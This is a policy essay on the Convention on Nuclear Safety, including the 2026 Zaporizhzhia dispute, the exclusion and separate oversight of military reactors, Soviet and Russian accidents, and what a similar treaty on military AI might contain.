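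Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after Chernobyl. It also arranges confidential visits by people from other plants. Blix told the 1994 conference that it played an "important and unique part" in giving operators expertise and support. But an insurance premium is a weaker threat to a state-owned company whose government will cover its losses. Visitors who concentrate on daily operations can also miss a mistake in the original design; TEPCO was a member of WANO, and its sea wall was still too low.

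If operators were candid mainly in these company reviews, the frank material would be in the reviews' confidential files, and national reports would describe programmes in more general terms. The American national report fits this quite well, since INPO helped the NRC to write it but keeps its own reports on individual plants confidential. INPO and WANO are therefore a poor explanation for states' candour in Vienna, though a good one for safer plants.

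### Who asked questions in 2026?

Fear should also show up in the questions. A country without reactors has nothing to learn for its own plants, so if it questions its neighbours, worry is a likely motive. Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway have no nuclear power plants, and all of them asked questions in the 2026 round. On the other hand, Qatar asked none, although it lies just across the water from the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. Moldova, which borders Ukraine, asked none either and sent no report. (A small regulator may simply lack the staff.)

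Shared fear seems to best explain why the forum exists. It brought governments to Vienna after Chernobyl, and it probably keeps many of them coming back, since attending is little burden and lets them question their neighbours. The evidence suggests that publicity at home better explains what states put in their reports, with aid and European law also mattering in particular regions. This judgement rests on scattered evidence. Separating these motives properly would require comparing a large set of national reports with what the states knew when they wrote them, and nobody has done that.

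### The dispute over Zaporizhzhia

Most of this record comes from states that were at peace with each other. The six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, is a harder test. Russian troops seized it in March 2022, and President Putin decreed it Russian federal property that October. The parties argued about the plant when they met in March 2023 and again in April 2026.

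Russia stated in its 2026 national report that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction, according to a written statement that Euratom and every EU state except Hungary made for the review meeting at the IAEA. They condemned the claim as invalid under international law and told Russia to withdraw. Eleven other countries, including Ukraine, Japan and Canada, aligned themselves with the statement.

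Ukraine told the other parties that it could only partially meet its obligations because it had lost control of one of its installations. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site. The European statement lists ten articles of the convention that Russia prevents Ukraine from carrying out, including those on inspection, qualified staff and emergency plans. The 1994 convention sets out duties for each state to perform at its own plants, but does not provide for one party stopping another from performing them.

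The *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations* (2026), from the European regulators' groups ENSREG and WENRA, also accuses Russia of deliberate and repeated actions that compromise the convention's principles. Russia blames Ukrainian forces for attacks on the plant.

The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that under Article 4 only Ukraine was entitled to report on Zaporizhzhia, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Article 4 requires each party to take the measures it needs to meet its obligations, within its national law, but doesn't mention occupied plants. Article 2 is more important here because it defines a state's installations as those "under its jurisdiction". Most of the world and the IAEA regard Zaporizhzhia as Ukrainian, but Russia also claimed jurisdiction over it.

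The parties adopted their summary report by consensus, which required neutral wording. The report states that "one Contracting Party" could only partially fulfil its obligations because of an armed conflict, without naming Ukraine or Russia in that sentence. According to a footnote, some parties made "disagreeing statements" on the reporting about the plant, which can be found in the president's report. The summary neither accepts nor rejects Russia's claim. The Europeans still welcomed its mention of the situation.

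A Country Group could not have done much better. A reviewer might have wanted to know how many qualified operators were on shift at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine had the recognised right to answer but could not send anyone to count them. Russia could count them, but its opponents denied that it had any right to report, and a state that asked Russia might seem to accept that right. Nobody in the group could go and check. The IAEA does have staff at the plant, but under a separate arrangement, and the European statement urges that their access be preserved "without limitation". Even a perfect technical account from them would not settle who was entitled to run the plant.

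The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the president of the meeting had asked delegates to stick to technical matters, which kept the rest of the review going. Russia and Ukraine both attended, submitted reports and replied to the questions they received. While at war, Ukraine sent 276 questions to other parties, about 5% of the round's total. Russia was one of three countries that gave presentations at the session on strengthening regulators.

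So Russia and Ukraine kept reporting, at least on plants that neither side disputed. Their shared interest in preventing accidents did not protect Zaporizhzhia. A large radioactive release there could contaminate territory that Russia holds and might reach Russia, yet Russia accepted that risk when it sent troops to take the plant. Russia also had far more to lose from disclosure than before, because an honest account of damaged power lines or missing staff would help Ukraine argue that Russia should leave. The Russian government was already under heavy sanctions and had little to fear from another rebuke in Vienna.

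At the 1994 conference that adopted the convention, Croatia's delegate warned how vulnerable nuclear plants were to armed attack. Her country was at war and owned half of a plant across the border in Slovenia. The convention contains no rule against such attacks.

Other governments did act on their fear. Some told the 2026 meeting that they had taken extra emergency measures in case the war caused a release of radioactivity, and some were sending help to keep the affected plants safe. They could do both without believing Russia's report.

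## Why were military reactors left out, and how were they overseen instead?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety doesn't apply to the reactors of armed forces, even in peacetime. Article 3 limits the treaty to nuclear installations, and Article 2 defines one as a "land-based civil nuclear power plant" under a party's jurisdiction, together with the storage and treatment facilities on the same site that serve it.

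| Words in Article 2 | What they exclude | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | Reactors on ships and floating platforms | Submarines, aircraft carriers, Russia's civil icebreakers |
| Civil | Reactors that serve military purposes | Reactors that make plutonium for warheads |
| Nuclear power plant | Research reactors and factories that handle nuclear material | Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, warhead factories |

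A submarine's reactor fails the definition twice, since it is neither on land nor civil.

The article doesn't define "civil", so each government classifies its own reactors. In 1994 Russia still ran three reactors in the closed Siberian cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk. The Soviet Union had built them to make plutonium for weapons, but they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby residents. Russia shut the last one only in 2010. The reactors were old and had no containment buildings, which mattered to people living downwind whatever the plutonium was for. If Russia called them defence reactors, no other party could overrule it.

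In 1995, the State Department told President Clinton that in the United States the treaty covered every commercial reactor licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plus one experimental reactor belonging to the Department of Energy. That department also makes American nuclear warheads, but the treaty did not cover its weapons plants.

### The objections of 1994

India objected most persistently. According to the IAEA's record of the conference, its delegate said on the first morning that a nuclear safety convention should cover all nuclear power plants, "both civil and military", and he repeated this on the last day. When India signed the treaty, it made a non-binding declaration, which the IAEA still lists, expressing its hope that the safety of military plants "would also be given attention".

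Egypt wanted the treaty to include military and research reactors, arguing that accidents at military sites were "no less dangerous" than accidents at civil ones. Iran had wanted it to cover the whole fuel cycle, civil and military, and called the narrower scope unfortunate. Cuba's delegate said the original aim had been a high level of safety in all facilities. Mexico suggested that later conventions might deal with waste, other fuel-cycle plants and "possibly military installations as well".

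None of these countries had a nuclear navy in 1994, so the burden of a wider treaty would have fallen mostly on others. Egypt's wording could also have covered Israel's reactor at Dimona, if Israel had joined. These countries did not press the matter very hard. None of the amendments that the IAEA printed would have added military reactors, and the one that India submitted alone was to change the word "document" to "report" in Article 25.

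In 2000, two years after testing nuclear weapons, India itself removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does weapons work, from the oversight of its civil nuclear regulator. The centre has supervised its own safety since.

The American delegate defended the narrow scope by saying that civil power plants "posed the greatest safety risk" because they hold the most radioactive material and stored energy. He was comparing them with other parts of the *civil* fuel cycle, so his argument explains why the treaty covers power plants and not enrichment plants. The claim is also true of a single large power reactor compared with a single submarine reactor, which is much smaller. But it gives little reason to exclude military sites in general, since some hold enormous quantities of radioactive waste.

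Military sites also had a history of serious accidents. In September 1957 a tank of waste from plutonium production exploded at Mayak, a Soviet weapons complex in the Urals, and contaminated a long strip of land. Two weeks later a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale and released radioactive iodine over the surrounding dairy farmland. Until Chernobyl, these were the worst nuclear accidents either country had suffered.

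Secrecy is a more convincing reason than risk for leaving out military reactors, though the American delegate did not mention it. An honest safety report on a submarine reactor would help a rival work out the boat's top speed, its time between refuellings, the noise of its pumps and the largest shock it can survive. The five states that had nuclear navies in 1994 also had some of the largest civil programmes, and a safety treaty without them would have been nearly pointless. The experts had agreed to limit the treaty to civil plants a year before the conference, and Switzerland's warning against reopening the text also applied to this compromise.

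### Finland's proposal

At an informal meeting in March 1994 to prepare for the conference, Finland raised the safety of military facilities and of waste. It wanted each party to make a unilateral political commitment, at national level, to apply the convention's principles to all its nuclear activities, with no duty to report on them to other countries or submit them for review. It did not ask for military facilities or waste to come under the treaty.

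Under this formula, a government with nuclear submarines might have announced that it would give their safety due priority, assess the reactors before and during service, and keep the regulator separate from the people who operate the boats. It would not have had to report to anyone on how it did so. Finland's delegate told the conference that his delegation had the impression that all parties would take the principles into account in all their nuclear activities, though he gave no evidence for this. The Swiss delegate said that his country "particularly welcomed" the proposal.

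A pledge reveals no secrets, so the formula removes the state's strongest reason to refuse. It also removes what makes the peer review useful, because without a report, foreign engineers can't ask about problems such as a missing flood study. Any effect the pledge has is domestic. A naval safety officer could quote it to an admiral who wanted to skip an inspection, and journalists and legislators could quote it to the government after an accident.

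Two countries made pledges of this kind on the last day of the conference. Finland said it would apply the principles, "as appropriate", to other uses of nuclear energy as well as to power plants, and hoped all other states would follow. Sweden said it would voluntarily apply the relevant provisions to all its nuclear installations, including waste management, and urged others to do the same. Neither country mentioned military sites or had any military reactors.

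No nuclear-armed state appears to have made the pledge in Finland's terms. The IAEA's list of declarations under the convention, as it stood in February 2020, contains no such pledge from any party. Britain comes closest in its domestic policy. Where safety law exempts the armed forces, the Ministry of Defence aims for results at least as good as the law would require, so far as is reasonably practicable. But Britain did not offer this policy to the other parties as a commitment under the convention.

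Governments may have refused to bring military reactors under the convention because they took its obligations seriously, even though nobody could have checked their compliance. Article 8 requires effective separation between the regulator and bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. This is hard to reconcile with the American naval programme, in which one organisation designs reactors, supports their operation and regulates them. To make the pledge sincerely, the United States would have had to break up that organisation or explain why the principle of separation didn't apply to it.

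### Military activities in two other treaties

Eight years earlier, after Chernobyl, governments had agreed to a treaty with a broader scope, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2019). The treaty applies to accidents at "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors under the sea. Its list of facilities also includes fuel-cycle plants and waste sites, and does not contain the word "civil".

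A state has to notify others only when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that could matter for safety in another state. It must then immediately tell the countries that the release may affect, directly or through the IAEA. It has to give the time and nature of the accident, and its exact location "where appropriate", which leaves a navy some room to keep a submarine's position secret. Most of the other required information concerns the release: how much material escaped, its chemical form, how high it rose, and the weather conditions.

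Nuclear weapons are not on the list, so a fire on an aircraft carrying a warhead falls under Article 3, under which states "may" notify others but are not required to. In 1986 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states announced that they would give notice voluntarily. China, for example, confirmed in writing that it would report accidents not on the list if they might have radiological effects across borders.

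The 1997 Joint Convention, on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, uses the same kind of peer review as the Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to the IAEA's summary, the treaty excludes military material unless a state declares it for the purposes of the convention or transfers it permanently to an exclusively civilian programme. A drum of sludge from a weapons plant can therefore come under the treaty when it is permanently transferred to such a programme, even if its contents haven't changed.

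The Joint Convention's preamble has a sentence much like Finland's formula. It recognises that excluded military fuel and waste "should be managed in accordance with the objectives stated in this Convention" (FCDO, 2012). The sentence creates no duty to report, and a preamble does not bind states in the way an article does, but it puts into an agreed text what Finland could only ask states to promise individually.

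| Treaty | Are military reactors or materials covered? | What the state must disclose about them |
|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | All reactors, but not nuclear weapons | Basic facts about an accident, if a significant release may cross a border |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | No | Nothing |
| Joint Convention (1997) | Only if the state declares them or hands them to a civilian programme | Nothing until then |

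States accepted a duty to report accidents at military reactors under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the treaty that requires the least disclosure about how a reactor works. A notice about a radioactive cloud reveals little that a neighbour's detectors would not soon pick up anyway. A safety report, by contrast, describes the reactor before any accident, while its details are still secret.

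### The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Without a treaty, the safety of military reactors and weapons plants depended on whatever overseers each government chose to create. The most open of these is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an American agency with about a hundred staff. The Department of Energy had been regulating itself, and Congress created the board in 1988 after years of bad news about the plants where the department and its predecessors had made warheads.

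The President appoints the board's five members, with the consent of the Senate. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can hold public hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, station its own inspectors at the sites, and require the Secretary of Energy to report on a safety problem by a set date.

The board cannot order the department to fix anything. When it finds a serious problem, it sends the Secretary a recommendation, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the President, who makes the decision. Congress excluded warhead design and naval reactors from the board's authority.

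The board publishes its recommendations, most of its letters and its inspectors' weekly reports, except for classified material. In October 2009 it warned publicly about the building at Los Alamos where the department handles plutonium for weapons. It found that an earthquake could start a fire there, which might expose people outside the site to radiation doses far above the department's own guideline. The department accepted the board's recommendation and began strengthening the building. A year later, Japan submitted its national report under the convention without mentioning what a combined earthquake and tsunami might do to a civil plant. The American weapons laboratory was more open about this kind of risk than the Japanese power industry because an outside body had the right to inspect the laboratory and publish its findings.

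The department did not always welcome the board's oversight. In May 2018 it issued an order that restricted what information its staff and contractors could give the board, allowing them to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. The order also exempted lower-hazard buildings and defined the public as people outside the site fence, which cast doubt on the board's role in protecting workers. The board held hearings and objected that the order had no basis in law. In December 2019 Congress sided with the board and gave it a statutory right to "prompt and unfettered access". The department revised its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two bodies signed an agreement on how to work together.

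Vacancies have since become a bigger problem for the board than being refused access. At the start of 2025 it had only two of its five members, one short of a quorum, and one of those members' terms ended that October. Congress had allowed the chair to use the board's powers without a quorum for a limited time. The board's legal rights were thus stronger than in 2018, but its standing in 2026 depended on whether the President nominated new members and the Senate confirmed them. The board's own chairman had proposed abolishing it in 2017, but a government can also weaken an overseer it finds inconvenient by leaving seats vacant, without repealing any of its powers.

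### Naval Reactors and the British regulator

The US Naval Reactors programme is responsible for every reactor in the American fleet, from design through operation to disposal. It is part of both the Department of the Navy and the Department of Energy. The heads of the two departments choose a single director, with the President's approval, for a term of eight years. This is unusually long for a senior officer, so a director is likely to still be in office when the results of a bad decision appear.

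Naval Reactors regulates itself, with occasional outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed new reactor designs but cannot reject them. GAO examined the programme's laboratories and training sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies. The programme publishes yearly reports on the radiation doses its workers receive and on radioactivity in the harbours its ships use, but it does not publish safety analyses of its reactors.

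Britain has a separate regulator, but it is part of the ministry it regulates. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees submarine reactors and nuclear weapons where the ordinary licensing law doesn't apply. The Ministry of Defence appoints its head, who reports through the Defence Safety Authority. That authority has its own charter from the Defence Secretary and a chain of command separate from the fleet's. The regulator can refuse to authorise an activity. At sites such as the Aldermaston warhead factory and the Devonport dockyard, it shares the work with the civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which publishes its findings.

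For about ten years the ministry published the defence regulator's annual reports, which were fairly blunt and repeatedly warned that the programme was short of qualified nuclear engineers. The ministry stopped publishing them after the 2014–15 report, citing national security. The regulator presumably kept writing warnings, but Parliament and the public could no longer read them in full.

At Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, engineers found a fault in a naval reactor and the ministry acted on it, but the public did not learn of it for more than two years. The Navy ran a test reactor there ahead of those in its submarines to discover faults early. In January 2012 operators found low levels of radioactivity in its cooling water, probably caused by a tiny breach in the metal around a piece of fuel. The ministry told the Scottish environmental regulator some months later and asked it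 to keep the matter secret. The Defence Secretary told Parliament in March 2014, when he announced that a submarine with the same type of reactor would get new fuel at a cost of about £120 million.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Power over the programme | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The President, with Senate consent | Can demand access and answers, but only recommend repairs | Recommendations, letters, weekly site reports |
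| US Naval Reactors | The Navy and Energy secretaries, with the President's approval | Full control, as designer and regulator | Yearly figures on doses and harbour monitoring |
| UK Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | The Ministry of Defence | Can refuse to authorise activities | Annual reports until 2014–15, little since |

### Chazhma Bay, 1985

On 10 August 1985, a crew was refuelling a Soviet nuclear submarine at a naval shipyard in Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. They had put the reactor's lid back, found that it leaked, and lifted it again with a floating crane. The control rods, which keep the chain reaction from starting, were still attached to the lid. By most accounts, the wake of a passing boat rocked the crane, which pulled the lid and rods too high. The reactor started up instantly and exploded. Ten men died at once, and clean-up crews received large doses of radiation.

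People at the shipyard detected the accident. Because the fuel was new, it had built up few long-lived radioactive products, and most of the contamination fell on the bay and the nearby forest. No foreign government is known to have announced a reading at the time. The Soviet authorities did not tell the public or neighbouring countries, and detailed accounts came out only in the early 1990s, around the time the Soviet state collapsed.

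The duty to notify did not exist yet, because governments only adopted the 1986 convention 13 months later. The convention might not have helped even if it had been in force. It covers a submarine reactor only if a significant release may cross a border, and the Soviet Union could have argued that this would not happen.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

At the end of September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The levels were harmless to people in Europe. French and German radiation agencies announced the finding in early October and traced the cloud to the southern Urals. The French agency estimated that a release this large in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the source.

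Suspicion fell on Mayak, which now reprocesses spent fuel as well as doing defence work, and whose workers live in a closed city. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied any accident. In November the Russian weather service published readings of ruthenium far above normal levels in villages near the site, but Rosatom still denied that Mayak was the source. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. In 2019 a large group of European scientists, led by Olivier Masson, published more than 1,300 measurements, which pointed to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. The Russian government has never admitted a release.

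The factory in this case was on a closed site, but it was probably doing civil work when the accident happened. Hopp and colleagues (2020) analysed the ruthenium's isotopes and found that they matched fuel from a civil power reactor. The state denied the accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would not have applied even to civil work there, because it covers only power plants and this was a reprocessing plant. The 1986 convention does cover fuel-cycle facilities, but Russia could have said that such weak traces had no significance for safety abroad.

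### The explosion near Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed and injured people at a naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Russia's Defence Ministry said the same day that a liquid-fuelled engine had blown up and that no harmful substances had escaped. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice on its website that its sensors had shown a short rise in radiation, but the notice soon disappeared.

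Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said that five of its employees had died while working on a "radioisotope power source". On 13 August the Russian weather service confirmed that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached 4 to 16 times the normal level. It later reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in its samples. These form when atoms split, so they suggested a working reactor rather than the kind of battery usually called a "radioisotope power source".

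The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests detected the blast. Several of its radiation stations inside Russia then stopped sending data for some days, and a Russian official said that sending it was voluntary. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that the explosion had followed a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea bed. Russia has not confirmed this.

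Doctors in Arkhangelsk said they had treated some of the injured without being warned that the men were contaminated. Finland's formula would have applied to this case, because a pledge to follow the convention's principles would have included Article 16 on emergency plans. Warning the hospital about the contamination would have revealed very little about the missile.

| Accident | First to detect it | What the state admitted | When |
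|---|---|---|---|
| Chazhma Bay, 1985 | People at the shipyard | A reactor explosion with ten deaths | Years later |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | European monitoring stations | High readings near Mayak, but no accident | About seven weeks later |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | City sensors and foreign instruments | An explosion, then deaths involving a radioactive source | The same day, and two days later |

### Secrecy or weak oversight?

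The civil record looks better than this. People in Pennsylvania knew about the Three Mile Island accident on the day it happened, and television cameras filmed the explosions at Fukushima. But the three military and closed-site cases all come from the Soviet Union and Russia, so a fair comparison needs to use civil accidents from the same countries.

The Soviet Union was secretive about civil accidents too. In 1975 fuel melted in a reactor at the Leningrad power plant, of the same type as Chernobyl's, and the authorities hid it from the public and told the staff of similar plants too little. They admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days because Sweden had already found the fallout. If the Chazhma Bay accident had contaminated a Swedish power station, they would probably have admitted that too. Detection abroad explains more of the difference in disclosure between the two accidents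 than Chazhma Bay being military does. But detection doesn't always lead to an admission. Much of Europe detected the ruthenium cloud, and Russia still admitted no accident.

Secrecy is a good explanation for the late and partial admissions, but not for the accidents themselves. When a control rod was lifted out of a submarine reactor because somebody had left it attached to the lid, a strict overseer on the quay could have stopped the work without telling any outsiders. In Russia, oversight became weaker just as the country was opening up. In 1995 President Yeltsin transferred the supervision of military nuclear sites from the civil regulator to the Defence Ministry. From then on the ministry supervised the safety of its own programmes, and outsiders have little way of knowing how strictly.

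The American nuclear navy is the strongest evidence that secrecy alone does not make reactors dangerous. Its reactor designs are among the country's most closely guarded secrets. It has run reactors since the 1950s, for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and says that none has had an accident or a release that harmed people or the environment. The Soviet navy was just as secretive and used reactors for the same purpose over the same decades, but it had a series of fatal reactor accidents, including the one at Chazhma Bay.

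Much of the evidence for the American record comes from the Navy itself, which could be hiding smaller incidents but could not easily hide a large release. American submarines and carriers visit foreign ports, and Japan takes its own radiation measurements at the ones they use. These visits also give the Navy a reason to be careful apart from any treaty, because a host government that lost confidence could close its harbours. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had leaked traces of radioactivity for up to two years, including in Japanese ports. The Navy told Japan about the leak, but the crew had not noticed it for most of that time.

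The programme achieved this without ever having independent regulation. Its first head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for more than thirty years, interviewed officer candidates himself and insisted on hearing about small faults directly from the ships. The civil industry later borrowed from him. The first president of INPO, the American operators' safety body, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. So a safety body inside a secretive organisation can work if it has technical skill, a long-serving head and the authority to keep a ship in port.

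Other American military reactors did not do as well. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen died at a small Army reactor in Idaho when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand, a mistake that the design should have made impossible. The Army belonged to the same government as the Navy and had access to much the same science. A foreign government that read official descriptions of both programmes in 1960 would have had trouble telling which was safer.

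## What would a convention of this kind for military AI contain?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes a usable first draft of a treaty on military AI. Most of its articles still make sense with "military AI system" in place of "nuclear installation", because they deal more with regulators, tests and plans than with nuclear technology. But several rely on facts about power plants that aren't true of software.

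| Part of the nuclear convention | Counterpart for military AI | What fails to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: land-based civil power plants (Articles 2 and 3) | AI that ranks or selects targets, or controls weapons | A power plant stays a power plant. An army can turn office software into a targeting aid with an update. |
| National report on each obligation (Article 5) | A report on how the state tests, approves and monitors military AI | Foreign engineers already know most reactor types. They know little about a rival's software. |
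| Regulator separate from promoters and users (Article 8) | A national certifier | A defence ministry buys, uses and approves its own systems. |
| Prime responsibility on the licence holder (Article 9) | Prime responsibility on the armed service that fields the system | Several companies and a commander may each have shaped what the system does. |
| Safety assessment before operation and throughout life (Article 14) | Tests before fielding and after every significant update | A flood doesn't adapt to a plant's defences. An enemy adapts to a drone's. |
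| Tested emergency plans, with information for neighbours (Article 16) | Procedures for stopping the system and for contacting any state that it harms | The harm may be over in seconds, and the other state may take it for an attack. |
| Questions from other parties (Article 20) | Written questions between armed forces | The questioner could use the answer to defeat the system. |
| Right to withhold secrets (Article 27) | The same clause | National security could cover almost the whole subject. |

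### Duties that transfer well, and some that don't

The duties on human error transfer best. Article 12 requires states to allow for the limits of human performance, and Article 18 requires designs that people can operate reliably. For the hypothetical targeting aid, which gives an officer a ranked list of suspected missile launchers, a state would have to find out how carefully tired officers check entries far down the list. Article 19 is also useful because it requires each plant to have operating limits that reflect tests and experience. If the developers had tested the aid only over desert, such limits would rule out using it over snow-covered farmland until someone had tested it there.

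A reduced form of emergency planning might also work. If the hypothetical drone hits a convoy across the border, the most useful plan may be a phone number and an agreed message format, which reveal little about the drone but let the state using it tell the government there that the strike was an accident.

Responsibility is harder to assign, because one company may have trained a model, a contractor adapted it, and an officer chosen where to use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this in wartime, but it means that the developer, who may understand a fault best, can't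 correct it alone. Prime responsibility would therefore have to rest with the service that fields the system.

Even deciding when a military AI convention enters into force would be difficult. In 1994 Japan complained that the draft Convention on Nuclear Safety defined when a plant stops being a nuclear installation but not when it becomes one. Japan worried that states might then disagree about the date the treaty came into force. The negotiators settled on a physical test. Under the IAEA's text, the convention needed 22 ratifications, 17 of them from states with a reactor that had achieved criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. Software crosses no comparable physical threshold when it becomes a military system. A treaty that required ratification by the leading military AI powers would have to list them by name or let states declare themselves.

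The secrecy clause would probably weaken the convention most. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without telling the public. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The document is not classified, and the Pentagon posted earlier editions online. A foreign reviewer would want to read it before almost anything else, but the clause would let the United States decline to supply it.

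### A certificate would be an addition

The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not itself certify anything, so a treaty that relied on safety-only certification would need an extra article. This article would oblige each state to have a national certifier and to declare which kinds of system need its approval.

Foreign reviewers would then examine the certifier without seeing the drone. They could ask who appoints its head, how many engineers it employs, whether it can keep a system out of service, and how many systems it rejected in the past three years. A government can answer these questions without revealing how a weapon works. If the certifier had approved all sixty systems it examined, the reviewers should ask why, though developers may have withdrawn the weak ones beforehand.

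The closest published proposal is for civilian AI. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met common standards, rather than certifying companies or AI systems. States would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. The proposal was modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation regulators.

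Trager's scheme also reviews national regulators, but unlike the nuclear convention, it has a common standard and a penalty. It leaves out military AI and would be hard to extend to it. An army is unlikely to let foreign auditors watch its weapons tests, and an import ban has little effect on a weapon that a state builds for its own use. Withholding chips would be a stronger penalty, but it would limit what a state could build, so the treaty would no longer be about safety alone.

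Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a broader treaty with separate protocols, and list military AI as a possible subject for one. Their protocol on public safety would require a licence for higher-risk AI under common safety standards. States could develop still riskier systems only in a joint international laboratory, and would ban the most dangerous ones until sufficient safety measures existed. Safety-only certification resembles this scheme with the licensing kept and the restrictions on the riskier systems removed.

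A certificate could also increase risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety sometimes raises the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, a general who would not have trusted an uncertified drone near a border might send it there once it was certified.

### Four ways to define the scope

Negotiators would have to decide early which AI systems the treaty covers. Four clauses are worth comparing, including an unreported national pledge like the one Finland proposed in 1994.

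| Scope clause | The autonomous drone and the targeting aid | A commercial model that an army also uses | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil AI only | Not covered | Only its civil uses | Yes |
| All military AI | Covered | Only its military uses | Yes |
| A national pledge like Finland's | Covered by the pledge | Covered by the pledge | None |
| General-purpose models, wherever used | Only if they run on such a model | All its uses | Yes |

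**Covering civil AI only** would repeat the choice made in the 1994 nuclear convention, and Europe has already made that choice twice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties report periodically to a conference, much as parties to the nuclear convention do, but its Article 3 excludes matters of national defence.

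A convention on **all military AI** would cover too much. The Pentagon alone is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story about a GAO audit published in October. Some of these projects pick out targets, but a military supply office may also use AI to order spare parts, which foreign governments don't need reports on.

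Narrowing the clause to weapons would lead to disputes over definitions, because international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also include the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and commands many drones at once, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there. This seems right for a safety treaty. A clause that listed functions, such as ranking targets or choosing when to fire, would cover the targeting aid even though it carries no weapon.

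**A pledge like Finland's** would be the easiest to obtain, and the Pentagon's experience suggests how much it might achieve. In 2021 a Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The public knows how well ten AI projects followed them only because GAO surveyed the projects' officials. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. But officials from four projects said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

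**General-purpose models**, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of work. A clause on them would apply wherever a model was used, so nobody would have to decide whether the model was civil or military.

### A model that works in a hospital and a headquarters

A nuclear power plant is easier to classify as civil or military than an AI system is. Russia's reactors in Siberia made plutonium and also heated nearby homes, so a plant can serve both purposes. But each was a single reactor at a known site, and a government could declare it civil or military and keep that classification for decades.

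A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and any number of computers can run copies of it at once. One copy might summarise patients' records in a hospital while an identical copy summarises intercepted signals in a military headquarters. Staff at the headquarters could also use their copy both to plan canteen menus and to plan air raids. An inspector could not tell from the file how any copy was being used.

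American policy is bringing the civil and military uses of AI closer together. Trump's memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff. If they succeed, the newest civil models will also be in military use soon after release.

The AI Act exempts AI systems only when they are exclusively for military use. It applies to an image-analysis system that a company sells to both farmers and an army, but not to a version the company builds only for the army. This rule is sensible for a market regulator, but it ends European oversight when an army has the system adapted for its own use, which is when new faults may enter.

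In a dispute in the United States, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was over permitted uses of a product that the public could also buy. A treaty limited to civil AI would not have addressed this question, and one limited to military AI would have applied only once the Pentagon had the model.

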